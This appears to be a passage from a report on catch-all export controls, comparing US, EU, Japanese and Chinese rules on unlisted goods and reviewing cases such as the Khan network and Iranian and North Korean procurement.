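If the distributor applies for a licence, officials ask whether the steel suits the stated end use and whether that end use suits the buyer. They can establish little here because nobody has named the end user. Under section 744.2, they must also consider how significant the item is for nuclear purposes, whether it is for an enrichment plant, what assurances the buyer offers, and whether the buyer has a history of secret procurement. Other factors concern the importing country, including its treaty commitments, its acceptance of nuclear inspections, its own export controls and any intelligence about its intentions.

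One of these factors is whether the export would create an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to a nuclear explosive activity or an uninspected nuclear plant. An official could reasonably find a 20% risk unacceptable. The exporter's duty to apply therefore depends on a high probability, while the government can refuse at a much lower one. The gap makes sense as policy because the official has intelligence reports and the distributor has an email. But an exporter that applies out of caution may lose a sale it could lawfully have made without applying. It also has to wait for the answer, so many exporters would rather drop the customer.

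Anyone who wilfully violates the export control law, for example by shipping without a required licence, can be fined up to $1 million, and individuals can also be imprisoned for up to 20 years, according to the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*. Civil penalties do not require wilfulness. The law set their maximum at $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments had raised the fixed amount to $374,474, according to the eCFR, and it stayed there after the White House budget office (OMB) issued its *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. For the $400,000 steel order, the civil maximum would be $800,000 per violation. BIS can also bar a company from exporting, which could hurt a business more than the fine if it depends on foreign orders.

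BIS can impose a civil penalty on a company simply for shipping listed goods without a licence. In a catch-all case with no government notice, BIS must also show that the company had knowledge. Proving what a distributor thought about an email two years ago is hard, which is one reason the government has ways of putting companies on notice.

### When the government tells the exporter

Suppose an intelligence agency learns that the Dubai company buys for a centrifuge programme. BIS can pass on a warning in several forms, which its 2024 guidance sets out with the duties that follow from each:

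- **A supplier-list letter** names foreign companies that may be diverting goods. The recipient must look closely for red flags before selling to them.
- **A Project Guardian request** asks a company to watch for a particular buyer or product inquiry. If one turns up, the company should refuse or suspend the order and call BIS.
- **A red flag letter** warns a company that one of its existing customers may have illegally passed on the same type of item before. The company must resolve the red flag before it fills another order.
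- **An "is informed" letter** imposes a licence requirement on specified items going to specified buyers or destinations, or on specified activities.

BIS says that both a Project Guardian request and a red flag letter give the recipient knowledge of a high probability that a violation may occur. A company can overcome that knowledge by finding positive evidence that the customer's conduct is now lawful, and BIS advises it to keep detailed records of how it reached that conclusion.

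BIS can send an "is informed" letter when it sees an "unacceptable risk" of use in, or diversion to, a forbidden nuclear activity, so the letter can require a licence in the 20% case, which the knowledge test does not cover. The distributor needs the licence even if it has met the buyer, toured the die factory and become convinced that BIS is wrong. To prove a violation, the government has to show only that the company received the letter and made a covered sale without a licence.

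Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, can give a specific notice. They may give it by telephone if a signed letter follows within two working days. If the steel is already at sea, section 744.1 of the EAR requires the distributor to halt the shipment until it has a licence. A distributor that knows about the centrifuges needs a licence whether or not BIS has notified it.

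### Secrecy and appeal

The government does not usually publish these letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that they often precede wider public restrictions. Secrecy protects intelligence sources and also commercial information, since a letter may describe a company's products and customers. A recipient can tell the public about a letter, as the AI company Anthropic did in June 2026.

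American export control law also has a confidentiality clause. In a dispute over records about the Entity List, a court found that BIS had taken "too expansive a view" of the clause and had not adequately explained why publishing certain classified material would do harm, according to WorldECR (2025). The Entity List itself is public, so the government would probably have a stronger case for withholding a letter that identifies a suspected procurement agent.

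The other attraction of a letter is speed. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the letter as a way to impose a licence requirement at once, without first publishing a draft rule and inviting comments. BIS often consults the public on its rules, but section 4821 of the U.S. Code exempts most export control decisions from the statute that would require it to. A letter may also need less agreement within the government. An interagency committee decides who goes on the Entity List, with members from the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments and sometimes the Treasury. The head of BIS told a congressional committee in July 2026 that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

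If the distributor thinks the letter is a mistake, it can apply for the licence and argue its case in the application. It can probably also appeal. Under BIS's *Appeals and Judicial Review*, anyone "directly and adversely affected" by an administrative action has 45 days to appeal to the Under Secretary, who runs BIS. The rule excludes regulations, most penalties and decisions about removal from the public lists, but not individual notices. One weakness is that the head of the agency that sent the letter decides the appeal, or delegates the decision to another BIS official, and that decision is final. Another is that the licence requirement stays in force in the meantime unless the Under Secretary agrees to suspend it. The trading company in Dubai has arguably suffered more harm than the distributor, but it may never learn that the letter exists.

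Section 4821 also blocks the usual way for American companies to ask a judge to overturn an arbitrary agency decision. A company could probably still argue that BIS had violated the Constitution or exceeded its legal powers. If the decision rested on classified information, the government could show it to the judge privately, and the company would have to answer evidence it had not seen.

### Support by Americans, without an American export

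Suppose the distributor turns the order down, but one of its sales engineers, an American citizen, introduces the trading company to a steel mill in South Korea and takes a commission. The steel is Korean and never enters the United States, so section 744.2 does not apply to it.

Section 744.6 covers the engineer instead. The eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* bars US persons from giving "support" to certain weapons activities without a licence. US persons are American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, anyone in the United States, and American companies, including their foreign branches. Support includes shipping foreign goods between foreign countries, or helping someone else do so, if the person knows that the goods are for one of these activities. It also includes any contract, service or employment that the person knows "may assist or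 benefit" such an activity. Arranging finance, freight or negotiations can count as support, as can advising on how to harden the steel.

The phrase "may assist" makes this part of the rule broader than section 744.2, where the exporter must know that the item *will* be used in a forbidden activity. The broader rule applies to an engineer who knows that the customer is a bomb programme, even if the engineer does not know whether the programme will use the bars.

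The rule is narrower than section 744.2 in another respect, because its nuclear clause covers nuclear explosive devices but does not mention isotope separation. If the engineer knows only that the steel is for an enrichment plant under international inspection, section 744.6 probably does not apply. The Energy Department has separate rules on helping foreign nuclear programmes, and section 744.6 does not apply where another department already requires a licence or forbids the activity.

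The other clauses cover the kinds of missile, chemical and biological projects that the 1991 rule already reached, and foreign military intelligence, which BIS added in 2021. BIS must refuse a licence for WMD support that would make a "material contribution". It can also send "is informed" notices about activities as well as goods, and in 2022 it did so for work on Chinese chip factories.

The rule can at least deny a weapons programme American brokers, engineers and money, which partly addresses the old complaint that the programme can always buy the same pump elsewhere. The Korean mill can still sell unless Korean law stops it.

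### The same order in Europe, Japan and China

**The European Union.** A Dutch distributor with the same order would first check Article 4 of *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), which keeps the structure of the 1994 rule. An exporter needs a licence if it receives a government notice, but if it is itself "aware" of a WMD use, it only has to notify the authorities.

"Aware" in the EU regulation seems to require more certainty than the American "know". The regulation uses the same word for surveillance exports, and WorldECR (2024) reported that under EU guidelines on those exports, awareness implies "positive knowledge of the intended misuse". A mere possibility is not enough, although the guidelines expect exporters to take steps to inform themselves. An exporter that recognises a high probability of misuse but lacks positive knowledge may therefore need a licence in the United States but have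 no duty to report in the EU.

Member states can close this gap, because Article 4(3) still lets them require a licence when an exporter has "grounds for suspecting" a forbidden use. The Official Journal of the European Union (2026) lists the measures that states have notified. In a country with this rule, the anonymous die maker and the freight forwarder's warehouse might be sufficient grounds for suspicion.

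Article 9 lets a member state control unlisted goods on grounds of public security, including the prevention of terrorism, or human rights. Many such measures take the form of a national control list, which another member state can then use as the basis for a catch-all under Article 10. If the Netherlands listed 1,900 MPa bar, a Belgian exporter would need a licence under Article 10 only if the Belgian authorities informed it that the bars were or might be intended for a use of concern. Bird & Bird's *New EU export controls* points out that the exporter has no duty of its own to investigate under this article. Other member states can therefore use one country's technical work without adopting its list.

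**Japan.** The Japanese control list has 15 rows of specified items and a sixteenth that covers nearly all other goods, apart from food, timber and similar goods. Steel bars below the thresholds fall into row 16. Hamamoto explains that an exporter needs a licence for row 16 goods if either of two conditions is met. The "objective" condition is met when the exporter checks the end use and end user and learns of a risk that the goods will go into weapons. The "inform" condition is met when the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) sends the exporter a written notice.

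METI also publishes an End User List, which since September 2025 has named 835 organisations in 15 countries and regions. An exporter may still sell to one of them without a licence if it is clear that the goods will not be used for weapons development. The exporter therefore has to satisfy itself that there is no danger, rather than look for signs of it as it does with most buyers.

Japan revised its catch-all on 9 October 2025. Until then, it did not apply to exports to 27 trusted countries, known as Group A. METI can now send a notice about those exports too if it sees a risk that the goods will be passed on to a country of concern. An exporter shipping the steel to Germany still does not have to run the end-use and end-user checks, but it must stop if a notice arrives. The revision also requires exporters to consider conventional weapons as well as WMD when they ship certain unlisted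 goods, such as machine tools and integrated circuits, to countries outside Group A. Ordinary steel bound for Dubai is not one of these goods, so the exporter checks only for WMD and needs a licence on conventional-weapons grounds only if METI notifies it.

Japan punishes a catch-all violation outside Group A as severely as a list violation. An individual faces up to seven years in prison, and a company faces a fine of up to 700 million yen or five times the value of the goods, whichever is higher.

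Article 12 of China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, requires a licence for unlisted goods, technology and services if the exporter "knows or should know" of certain risks, or if the authorities notify it of them. The risks are use in WMD or their delivery systems, use for terrorism, and danger to China's "national security and interests". "Should know" covers exporters who were unaware of a risk but ought to have known about it, much as the abandoned American proposal of 2004 would have done. Danger to "national security and interests" is a very broad category, and gives exporters less guidance than a rule that describes a particular weapons activity.

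China's regulations on dual-use items, which took effect in December 2024, kept this catch-all and added a watch list of importers and end users, including those that do not cooperate with Chinese checks. A company applying for a licence to sell controlled goods to a buyer on the watch list must include a risk assessment.

| Rule | What the exporter must know or suspect | What follows | Effect of a government notice |
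|---|---|---|---|
| United States, section 744.2 | Positive knowledge, or awareness of a high probability | Licence required | Licence required |
| EU, Article 4(1) and (2) | Awareness, which implies positive knowledge | Exporter notifies; authorities decide | Licence required |
| EU, Article 4(3), where a state has adopted it | Grounds for suspecting | Licence required | Licence required |
| Japan, row 16, outside Group A | Checks show a risk of weapons use | Licence required | Licence required |
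| Japan, row 16, Group A | No checks required | None | Licence required since October 2025 |
| China, Article 12 | Knows or should know of a risk | Licence required | Licence required |

All four systems require a licence once the government has given notice, but differ mainly in what they expect of an exporter that has received no notice. The distributor that honestly estimates a 20% chance that its goods are for a centrifuge would probably need no licence in the United States or under the EU's common rule, but might well need one in Japan, China or an EU state with the suspicion test.

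### Can a small exporter know enough?

The old complaint that catch-alls make exporters do intelligence work is strongest for small companies. A large manufacturer can spread the cost of a compliance department over thousands of sales, while the Ohio distributor's owner has to check buyers alone, using a search engine. The distributor also has less power to insist on answers, since a buyer who dislikes the questions can go elsewhere.

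BIS considered the effect on small firms when it proposed the new definition in 2004. It found that 149 businesses had applied in 2003 for the kind of licence that depends on the exporter's knowledge, and estimated that up to 106 of them were small, using a broad definition of "small". It argued that its advice was free and its training cheap, at $75 to $350 a course. The proposal also made the duty to inquire depend on the exporter's circumstances. A manufacturer selling custom equipment within its own industry would have had to ask more than a distributor of standard goods.

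These points are reasonable, but course fees are a small part of the cost, which is mostly staff time and lost sales. The number of applicants cannot measure that cost either, because it leaves out companies that dropped a doubtful customer without applying and companies that had never heard of the rule.

Defenders of catch-alls reply that the exporter can use the red flags, the published lists and the government's letters to judge an order. This is largely right for an order as clumsy as the one from Dubai, with its evasive answers, because the distributor can see that something is wrong without access to classified information.

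BIS does not help all companies equally, though. In 2024 it sent some companies a list of nearly 700 foreign suppliers that might be diverting goods to Russia. It did not publish the list, and a spokesperson declined to explain why, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Suggests Exporters Use New Screening Database to Minimize Russia Risks* (2024). BIS instead recommended a public database that includes many of the same names, from the Open-Source Centre, a British research group. "Is informed" letters treat companies even less equally, because each letter binds only the company that receives it. A lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) complained that the items are not on the control list and that companies do not get equal treatment.

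Lists can also be wrong. An official at one company told Export Compliance Daily (2024) that BIS had named the company by mistake in a list attached to its letters. BIS confirmed by email that it had removed the company, but the company could not tell who still had the old version. BIS had published no procedure for getting off such a list. Publishing every list would treat exporters more equally, but it would spread mistakes more widely.

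European companies have a related complaint about reporting suspicions. Commenting on the draft surveillance guidelines, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2023) asked what a notification should contain, when the authorities had to answer, and what legal effect the answer would have. Small exporters can manage a duty to report much more easily if they get a prompt and binding reply.

Better lists and faster replies would do little to stop a careful buyer. Suppose the trading company had named a real die maker, supplied a convincing end-use statement and accepted the usual credit terms. The Ohio distributor would have seen no red flags and could lawfully have shipped the steel to a centrifuge programme. The government could have stopped the sale only if it already knew about the buyer and wrote to this distributor in time.

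## Extending catch-alls to military and surveillance uses

Almost every government agrees that nobody should sell rotor steel to a secret bomb programme. Governments would agree much less if the Ohio distributor's bars were going to a factory that makes gearboxes for Chinese army lorries. Armies also buy most of what civilians buy, including lorries, printers and bread. Requiring a licence for everything that any foreign army orders would overwhelm the licensing office, but requiring one only for weapons parts would leave out the machines that make those parts.

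Many companies serve both civilian and military customers. A workshop that overhauls airliner engines may also overhaul the air force's engines, and an exporter that sells it a test bench can't tell which engines it will be used to test. Governments that extended catch-alls beyond WMD therefore limited them by country, type of goods or buyer.

### The EU's clause for embargoed countries

The EU's military clause, adopted in 2000 and now in Article 4 of its 2021 regulation, can apply to any unlisted dual-use item, but only if the buyer's country or the destination is under an arms embargo. The procedure is the same as for WMD.

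In this clause, "military end use" means building the item into something on the member states' list of military goods, using production or test equipment to develop, make or maintain such goods, or using unfinished products in a plant that makes them. A lathe for a tank factory meets this definition. A sale to an army is not enough by itself, because the definition depends entirely on how the item is used, so mattresses for tank crews are not covered.

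For the military clause, the European Union counts only arms embargoes imposed by a decision or common position of its Council, by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or by a binding Security Council resolution. The EU's embargo on China rests instead on a political declaration that heads of government made in June 1989, after the killings around Tiananmen Square, so on its plain wording the clause probably does not apply to China.

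The EU went further for Russia, but through sanctions law. According to *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/328* (2022), in July 2014 the EU banned sales of dual-use goods to Russia for military use or to military end users, rather than requiring a licence for them. However, the ban applied only to goods on the dual-use list, so it was not a catch-all. Sanctions also need the agreement of every member state.

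### The American rule for China, 2007

The United States applied its military end-use rule only to China and only to certain items. BIS's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) required exporters to get a licence for these items if they knew, or BIS informed them, that the items were for a military end use in China. All the items were already on the American control list, in lightly controlled entries that normally required no licence for China. The rule combined the knowledge test of a catch-all with the limited coverage of a list, so it did not reach EAR99 goods such as the distributor's steel bars.

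BIS had proposed the rule in July 2006 and received 57 comments, totaling more than 1,000 pages. Many exporters objected that China could make the goods itself or buy them elsewhere. BIS then reviewed each proposed entry, giving most weight to its military usefulness but also considering its availability outside the United States and the volume of American sales. It cut the list from 47 entries to 31, which covered about 20 kinds of product, such as aircraft engines, lasers and inertial navigation systems.

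Another objection was that manufacturers could escape the rule by adding stronger encryption to their products. The proposal covered some products with weak encryption, but an existing exemption allowed products with stronger encryption to go to China. BIS dropped the entries for products with weak encryption.

The 2007 definition of military end use covered building an item into a military product, and the "use", development or production of such a product. American export law defined "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul *and* refurbishing. Under a literal reading, an item had to serve all six purposes, so a part that a Chinese air base wanted only for repairs might not have met the definition.

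Several commenters asked BIS to publish a list of military customers. BIS refused because the rule depended on how a buyer would use an item, not on who the buyer was. Exporters also pointed out that some European members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had no plans to apply similar controls to China. BIS agreed but added that other members were considering such controls.

BIS expected the military rule to affect about $5 million of exports a year. Few companies applied for a licence under it. Even after BIS extended the rule to military uses and users in Russia and Venezuela in 2014, it received only two or three applications a year for all three countries. BIS thought exporters didn't apply because they expected a refusal. They may also have failed to recognise military uses, and it isn't possible to tell from the number of applications which explanation matters more.

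### Military buyers as well as military uses, 2020

BIS's *Expansion of Export, Reexport, and Transfer (in-Country) Controls* (2020) widened the China rule. It added more than a dozen entries to the list of covered items, mostly for electronics, telecommunications and materials processing, and brought back the encryption products that BIS had dropped in 2007. Any one of the six activities in "use" was now enough to count as military end use, and the definition grew to include any item that "supports or contributes to" operating, repairing, developing or producing military goods. BIS would also presume that it should refuse license applications, instead of weighing each on its merits as before.

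The largest change extended the rule to military end users in China. The term includes the armed services, the national police, government intelligence agencies, and any person or company whose activities are intended to support military end uses. *BIS Tightens Export Controls* (2020), a briefing by the law firm Covington, warned that many Chinese companies might fall into this last group. A sale to one of them would then need a licence even if the item was for civilian use.

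An American company needs a licence to send a listed test bench for airliner engines to a workshop that also overhauls air force engines, if that work makes the workshop a military end user. The requirement is reasonable because the workshop could use the bench on air force engines too. But the definition of a military end user sets no minimum share of military work, so an exporter that learns that 3% of the workshop's business comes from the air force has to guess whether that is enough to meet it.

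BIS predicted that applications would rise only modestly, because exporters would still expect refusals. Instead it received several hundred applications in less than six months, and more than 80 requests for guidance. Some of the requests were about whether 34 particular organisations counted as military end users.

### Publishing the names

In December 2020 BIS published a list of military end users, giving exporters much of what it had refused them in 2007. BIS's *Addition of 'Military End User' (MEU) List to the Export Administration Regulations* (2020) named 57 organisations in China and 45 in Russia, including several subsidiaries of China's state aircraft-engine group. Legally, the list is an "is informed" notice addressed to everyone. BIS had previously told individual companies about these buyers through confidential letters, licence decisions and replies to questions, so publishing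 the list also addressed the complaint that competitors received different information.

An exporter that sells a covered item to a listed company without a licence breaks the rule, whatever it believed about the buyer. Under a catch-all, the exporter's knowledge matters, but the rule can also apply to buyers unknown to officials. BIS kept both the list and the catch-all, warning that it could not name every military end user and that exporters remained responsible for checking buyers not on the list.

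As an exception, BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, the current section 744.21, applies to a Chinese military end user outside China only if BIS has listed it. An exporter selling to an unlisted Chinese company's office in Singapore therefore does not have to decide whether the company is a military end user. The exporter still needs a licence if it knows that covered goods will go on to a military end use in China.

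Tongele and colleagues count 57 entries still on the list, all in China because BIS now puts Russian military end users on the Entity List instead. China certainly has more than 57 military suppliers. Some are on the Entity List, where licence requirements often cover more kinds of goods, but many are probably on neither list.

For Russia and Belarus, BIS has also extended section 744.21 to every item subject to the EAR. An American company therefore needs a licence to sell ordinary office chairs to a Russian infantry division, but not to a Chinese one. BIS can, however, require a licence for goods outside the China list by notifying the exporter.

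### Military intelligence and section 744.22

Intelligence organisations are a small part of any army, so it is practical to control everything they buy. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) created section 744.22, which took effect on 16 March 2021. The section requires a licence for any item subject to the EAR if the exporter knows that it is for a military-intelligence end use or end user in certain countries. Congress had directed the President in 2018 to control what Americans do for foreign military intelligence services, and BIS reasoned that these limits would achieve little without matching limits on goods.

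The section originally covered China, Russia, Venezuela, and countries that the United States broadly embargoes or considers sponsors of terrorism. BIS later added Belarus, Burma and Cambodia. Its current text, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, defines a military-intelligence end user as any intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed services or national guard, and names examples such as Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. The Intelligence Bureau needs a licence to buy even American office chairs, while a Chinese infantry division does not. Civilian intelligence agencies remain under section 744.21, which covers a shorter list of goods for China.

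The end-use half of the section is narrower. A military-intelligence end use means developing, producing, operating or repairing military goods that support an intelligence organisation of this kind, or building something into such goods. An ordinary computer for an outside contractor would not obviously qualify unless it was meant for the organisation itself or for work on military goods. The licence requirement applies if the exporter knows that an item is intended even "in part" for such a use or user, so it can cover a mixed order.

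BIS reviews licence applications under this section with a presumption of denial. It can also send an "is informed" notice for any item that it thinks carries an "unacceptable risk" of reaching a military-intelligence end user. It used this power in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic about AI models.

In *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), BIS proposed extending the restrictions on Americans' activities from military intelligence to armed forces, military production and intelligence agencies generally. According to Tongele and colleagues, the proposal would also have extended the military end-user controls to all items subject to the EAR. BIS received about 70 comments on this and a companion proposal on foreign security services. Several commenters wanted the restrictions on Americans to apply only to organisations BIS had named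 on the Entity List. BIS was still reviewing the military proposal in September 2025.

### Renamed buyers and the ownership rule

BIS created the Entity List in February 1997 to deal with nuclear proliferation, and later widened its criteria well beyond that. The committee that runs the list adds a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so a single department can keep a company on it.

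Starting a new company is much easier than getting off the list. Until 2025, the restrictions on a listed company applied to its branches but not to its legally separate subsidiaries, so it could set up a subsidiary and order through it. If BIS added the subsidiary to the list, the parent could set up another. The 2021 rule partly fixed this by letting BIS warn an exporter that a particular sale was meant to get around a listing, but BIS had to find out about the sale first.

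From 29 September 2025, BIS's Affiliates Rule automatically extended the restrictions on listed companies to any company at least 50% owned by one or more of them (Federal Register, 2025). The US Treasury had long used the same 50% ownership test for financial sanctions.

The rule adds together the stakes of listed companies and counts ownership through intermediate companies. If two listed companies own 30% and 25% of a buyer, the rule covers the buyer because their combined stake is 55%. If a listed company owns half of a second company, which owns half of a third, the rule also covers the third, even though the listed company's economic share in it is only 25%. BIS applied the same test to companies on the military end-user list.

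Unlike a catch-all, the Affiliates Rule could make an exporter liable even if it did not know who owned the buyer. The exporter had a duty to find out, and if it could not, it had to resolve the doubt, apply for a licence or find an exemption. The government's combined screening list would no longer contain every restricted company, so exporters would have to buy ownership data or research ownership themselves.

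A listed company could still reduce its stake to 49%. BIS treated a significant minority stake as a red flag, kept its power to list such companies individually, and asked the public whether the threshold should be lower.

BIS suspended the rule on 10 November 2025, about six weeks after it took effect. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) estimated that the pause would mean 245 fewer licence applications over the year. That is few for such a controversial rule, but the estimate leaves out both ownership searches and the sales that exporters would have abandoned.

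BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension of the affiliates rule through 10 January 2027. The rule will then return unless BIS extends the suspension again. For now, a parent's listing does not cover a separately incorporated subsidiary unless BIS lists the subsidiary too. This gap also matters for chip sales to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms.

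Although BIS had justified the rule as necessary for national security, the delay appears to have been part of trade diplomacy with China. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the truce between the two governments. On the day the extension took effect, China announced that it would suspend its own restrictions on certain American companies for two more months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). China's commerce ministry said that this carried out an agreement from the eighth round of trade talks.

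### Surveillance tools and human rights

Article 5 of the EU's 2021 regulation was the first EU-wide catch-all to make human rights abuse a trigger. It covers unlisted cyber-surveillance items that could be used for internal repression, or for serious violations of human rights and international humanitarian law. A government notice and the exporter's own awareness each have the same effect as under Article 4.

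Article 5 applies to exports to any country outside the EU, but only to a narrow class of products. WorldECR's *EU Council approves new guidelines on cyber-surveillance export controls* (2024) describes these as dual-use items "specially designed" for the covert surveillance of people through their data. It is not always clear which products qualify. Deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of internet traffic, has many legitimate cybersecurity uses but also enables some surveillance tools, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute.

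The forbidden use is also hard to recognise in advance. Steel delivered to a centrifuge plant usually has one purpose, but a police force can use the same phone-interception software against a kidnapper and then against a journalist. The exporter therefore has to predict how a government will behave for years after the sale.

The EU's guidelines give exporters some help. Helder, Klaui and colleagues (2024) explain in *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items Under Article 5* that exporters must check each transaction, assess how the buyer could misuse the product and plan how to limit the harm. One warning sign, which exporters can look for in their own brochures, is marketing that emphasises a product's covert abilities. Hughes Hubbard's *EU Commission publishes new guidelines on scope of catch-all controls* notes that the guidelines are not legally binding.

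Little is publicly known about how often governments have used Article 5, partly because their notices go to individual companies. The regulation took effect in September 2021, but the guidelines it required came out only in October 2024, so exporters had to interpret the clause without them for its first three years.

| Rule | Goods | Destinations | Forbidden use or user |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU military clause, since 2000 | Any unlisted dual-use item | Countries under an arms embargo | Incorporation into listed military goods, or their development, production or maintenance |
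| US military rule, 2007 | 31 full or partial control-list entries | China | Incorporation into military goods, or their "use", development or production |
| US military rule, 2020 | A longer list of entries | China, Russia, Venezuela | Anything that supports or contributes to military goods; military end users |
| Section 744.21, as of December 2024 | Listed entries; for Belarus and Russia, all items subject to the EAR | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua, Russia, Venezuela | As in 2020, but military intelligence falls under section 744.22 |
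| Section 744.22, as of February 2025 | All items subject to the EAR | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria, Venezuela | Military-intelligence organisations, and military goods that support them |
| EU Article 5, since 2021 | Unlisted cyber-surveillance items | All countries outside the EU | Internal repression; serious violations of human rights and humanitarian law |

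### What each side's law permits

In September 2021 the United States and the European Commission jointly declared that export controls should address human rights abuses, Chinese-style policies of merging civilian and military industry, and certain strategies for acquiring foreign technology. Wolf, Kilcrease and Helder (2022), in *Areas and Priorities for US and EU Export Control Cooperation*, doubted that European law allowed export controls for most of these purposes.

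US law lets the government restrict exports for broad reasons of national security or foreign policy, and since 2013 the EAR has stated that this includes some "purely civilian" items. The EU's regulation covers only dual-use items. To control items outside the supplier regimes' lists, EU member states can rely mainly on the catch-alls for WMD and arms embargoes, the surveillance clause, and national measures under Article 9 for public security or human rights.

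Wolf and colleagues accepted that no law stopped a member state from reading "public security" broadly, but argued that states had rarely used Article 9, had never defined the term and would need the political will to use it in a new way. They also argued that the Commission had no authority to make states control items that the regimes had not listed. Changing this would need every member's agreement. The Commission had already tried, beginning work in 2016 on wider powers over human rights and terrorism, but the states agreed only to the surveillance clause.

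Part of this argument has since weakened. In 2023 the Netherlands used Article 9 to control advanced chip-making machines, and the EU's 2025 list update included items on which the regimes had failed to agree. But both measures added goods to lists. Wolf and colleagues considered the legal basis for controlling particular end uses and end users for non-traditional reasons even weaker and largely untested. It is hard to see how a member state could use Article 9, which covers items, to write its own version of section 744.22.

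The European limits do have advantages, because exporters know roughly what governments may restrict and governments find it harder to adopt a control as a bargaining chip. The broad American powers let BIS act quickly. But allies have less reason to copy a control if they suspect that Washington will trade it away, and the Affiliates Rule gives them some grounds to suspect this.

In practice, joint action against a Chinese military buyer is uneven. Suppose the engine workshop orders a vibration test bench, which is on the American list. An American manufacturer that knows about the air force contract needs a licence, which BIS will probably refuse. A German manufacturer with the same knowledge probably has no duty under the EU's military clause, because the embargo on China does not meet the definition. Germany could add such benches to a national list under Article 9, and other member states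 could then warn their own exporters under Article 10, but each government would have to decide to act. American law covers a German-made bench only if it contains enough controlled American parts or comes from certain American technology, so the workshop could look for a bench that meets neither condition.

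## What catch-alls have caught and missed

Governments seldom announce that they have used a catch-all to stop a sale, and companies have even less reason to announce that they dropped one. Most of the public evidence comes from UN experts who investigated purchases by Iran and North Korea, from licensing statistics, and from a small number of trials.

### The Khan network

A. Q. Khan's early purchases show how little officials could do without a catch-all. From 1976 Khan was buying centrifuge equipment in Europe for Pakistan's nuclear programme. A Dutch company, Van Doorne Transmissie, sold Pakistan about 6,500 tubes of maraging steel. Dutch officials advised against the sale, but the tubes were not on the control list and the company shipped them anyway. In 1978 a British company supplied about 30 inverters, supposedly for a textile mill. Inverters can provide the high-frequency electricity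 that centrifuge motors need. Britain added them to its control list later that year, in time to block a larger second order.

Khan's network later sold to other countries. Salisbury (2024), in *Shopping For Mass Destruction*, reports that it gave North Korea about two dozen complete centrifuges around 2000. For Libya, it ordered centrifuge parts from a Malaysian engineering company, Scomi Precision Engineering, which said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry. Here the network exploited Malaysian law, which had no comprehensive controls on dual-use exports until 2010, rather than a threshold in the nuclear suppliers' list, which includes finished centrifuge parts. American and British intelligence tracked one consignment, and in October 2003 the ship carrying it diverted to Italy, where officials removed the parts. A Malaysian catch-all would have helped only if Scomi had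 recognised what it was making or been told.

### Iran's purchases below the thresholds

In 2010 the UN Security Council set up a panel of experts to investigate breaches of its sanctions on Iran. The panel's *Final report of the Panel of Experts* (2014) gives the clearest available count of how often known cases involved unlisted goods. The panel investigated 30 cases governments had reported, most linked to Iran's nuclear programme and a few to its missiles. Only 3 involved goods on the control lists that the sanctions used. The other 27 (90%) involved goods below those lists' thresholds, and the panel wrote that governments had stopped these under catch-alls.

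Catch-all controls failed in at least one case involving unlisted goods. Spanish officials refused licences for electrical discharge machines, which cut metal with sparks, but seven were still exported in April 2010 as part of sales to an alleged front company in Turkey. The end user was a turbine-blade manufacturer in Tehran that several governments had linked to Iran's nuclear and missile work. These machines are on the control lists only if they have two or more rotating axes, and the panel noted that this depends on the software.

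Another case concerned several hundred inverters that ran at up to 400 hertz, below the range the lists cover. Iran's centrifuges need about 1,000 hertz. Several experts told the panel that upgrading some of these inverters would not be difficult, while the manufacturer insisted it was impossible. If the experts were right, a buyer could have stayed below the threshold by ordering a lower-frequency inverter and upgrading it later.

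Valves show why tighter thresholds would not solve the problem. A valve is listed only if it is at least 5 millimetres across, has a particular seal, and is made of or lined with aluminium, nickel or certain of their alloys. Such valves are a small fraction of those an industrial-scale nuclear plant needs. Many of the rest resemble valves for the petrochemical industry. Iran also has a petrochemical industry, and it had used a petrochemical company as cover when buying valves for its heavy-water reactor at Arak.

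The control lists did cover some important goods. Officials found 7,200 kilograms of strong carbon fibre on a ship to Iran, addressed to a private individual in Mashhad. A set of aluminium alloy cylinders also counted as listed, although they were too weak to meet the strength threshold as shipped, because the alloy could reach it after heat treatment.

The UN Panel of Experts (2011) found that sanctions had clearly forced Iran to change how it bought goods below the control thresholds, although it still used front companies and concealed shipments. By 2014 the panel thought officials were finding it increasingly difficult to link such goods to a forbidden user or use.

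### North Korea's ordinary parts

North Korea has bought both listed and unlisted goods. Salisbury describes a North Korean agent who used European front companies in the 1990s to buy mass spectrometers, which can identify uranium and plutonium particles and are on the nuclear suppliers' list. North Korean buyers also sought frequency converters from Japan, large quantities of aluminium tube, and vacuum pumps. One trading company, Namchongang, reportedly bought gas masks, electric timers, steel pipes and transformers in Europe in the early 2000s.

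Some of Namchongang's purchases were for a reactor Syria was secretly building. According to reports that Salisbury cites, these purchases alerted the United States to North Korea's role in the project. Watching orders for ordinary goods can therefore reveal who is involved in a secret project, even when no one stops the sale.

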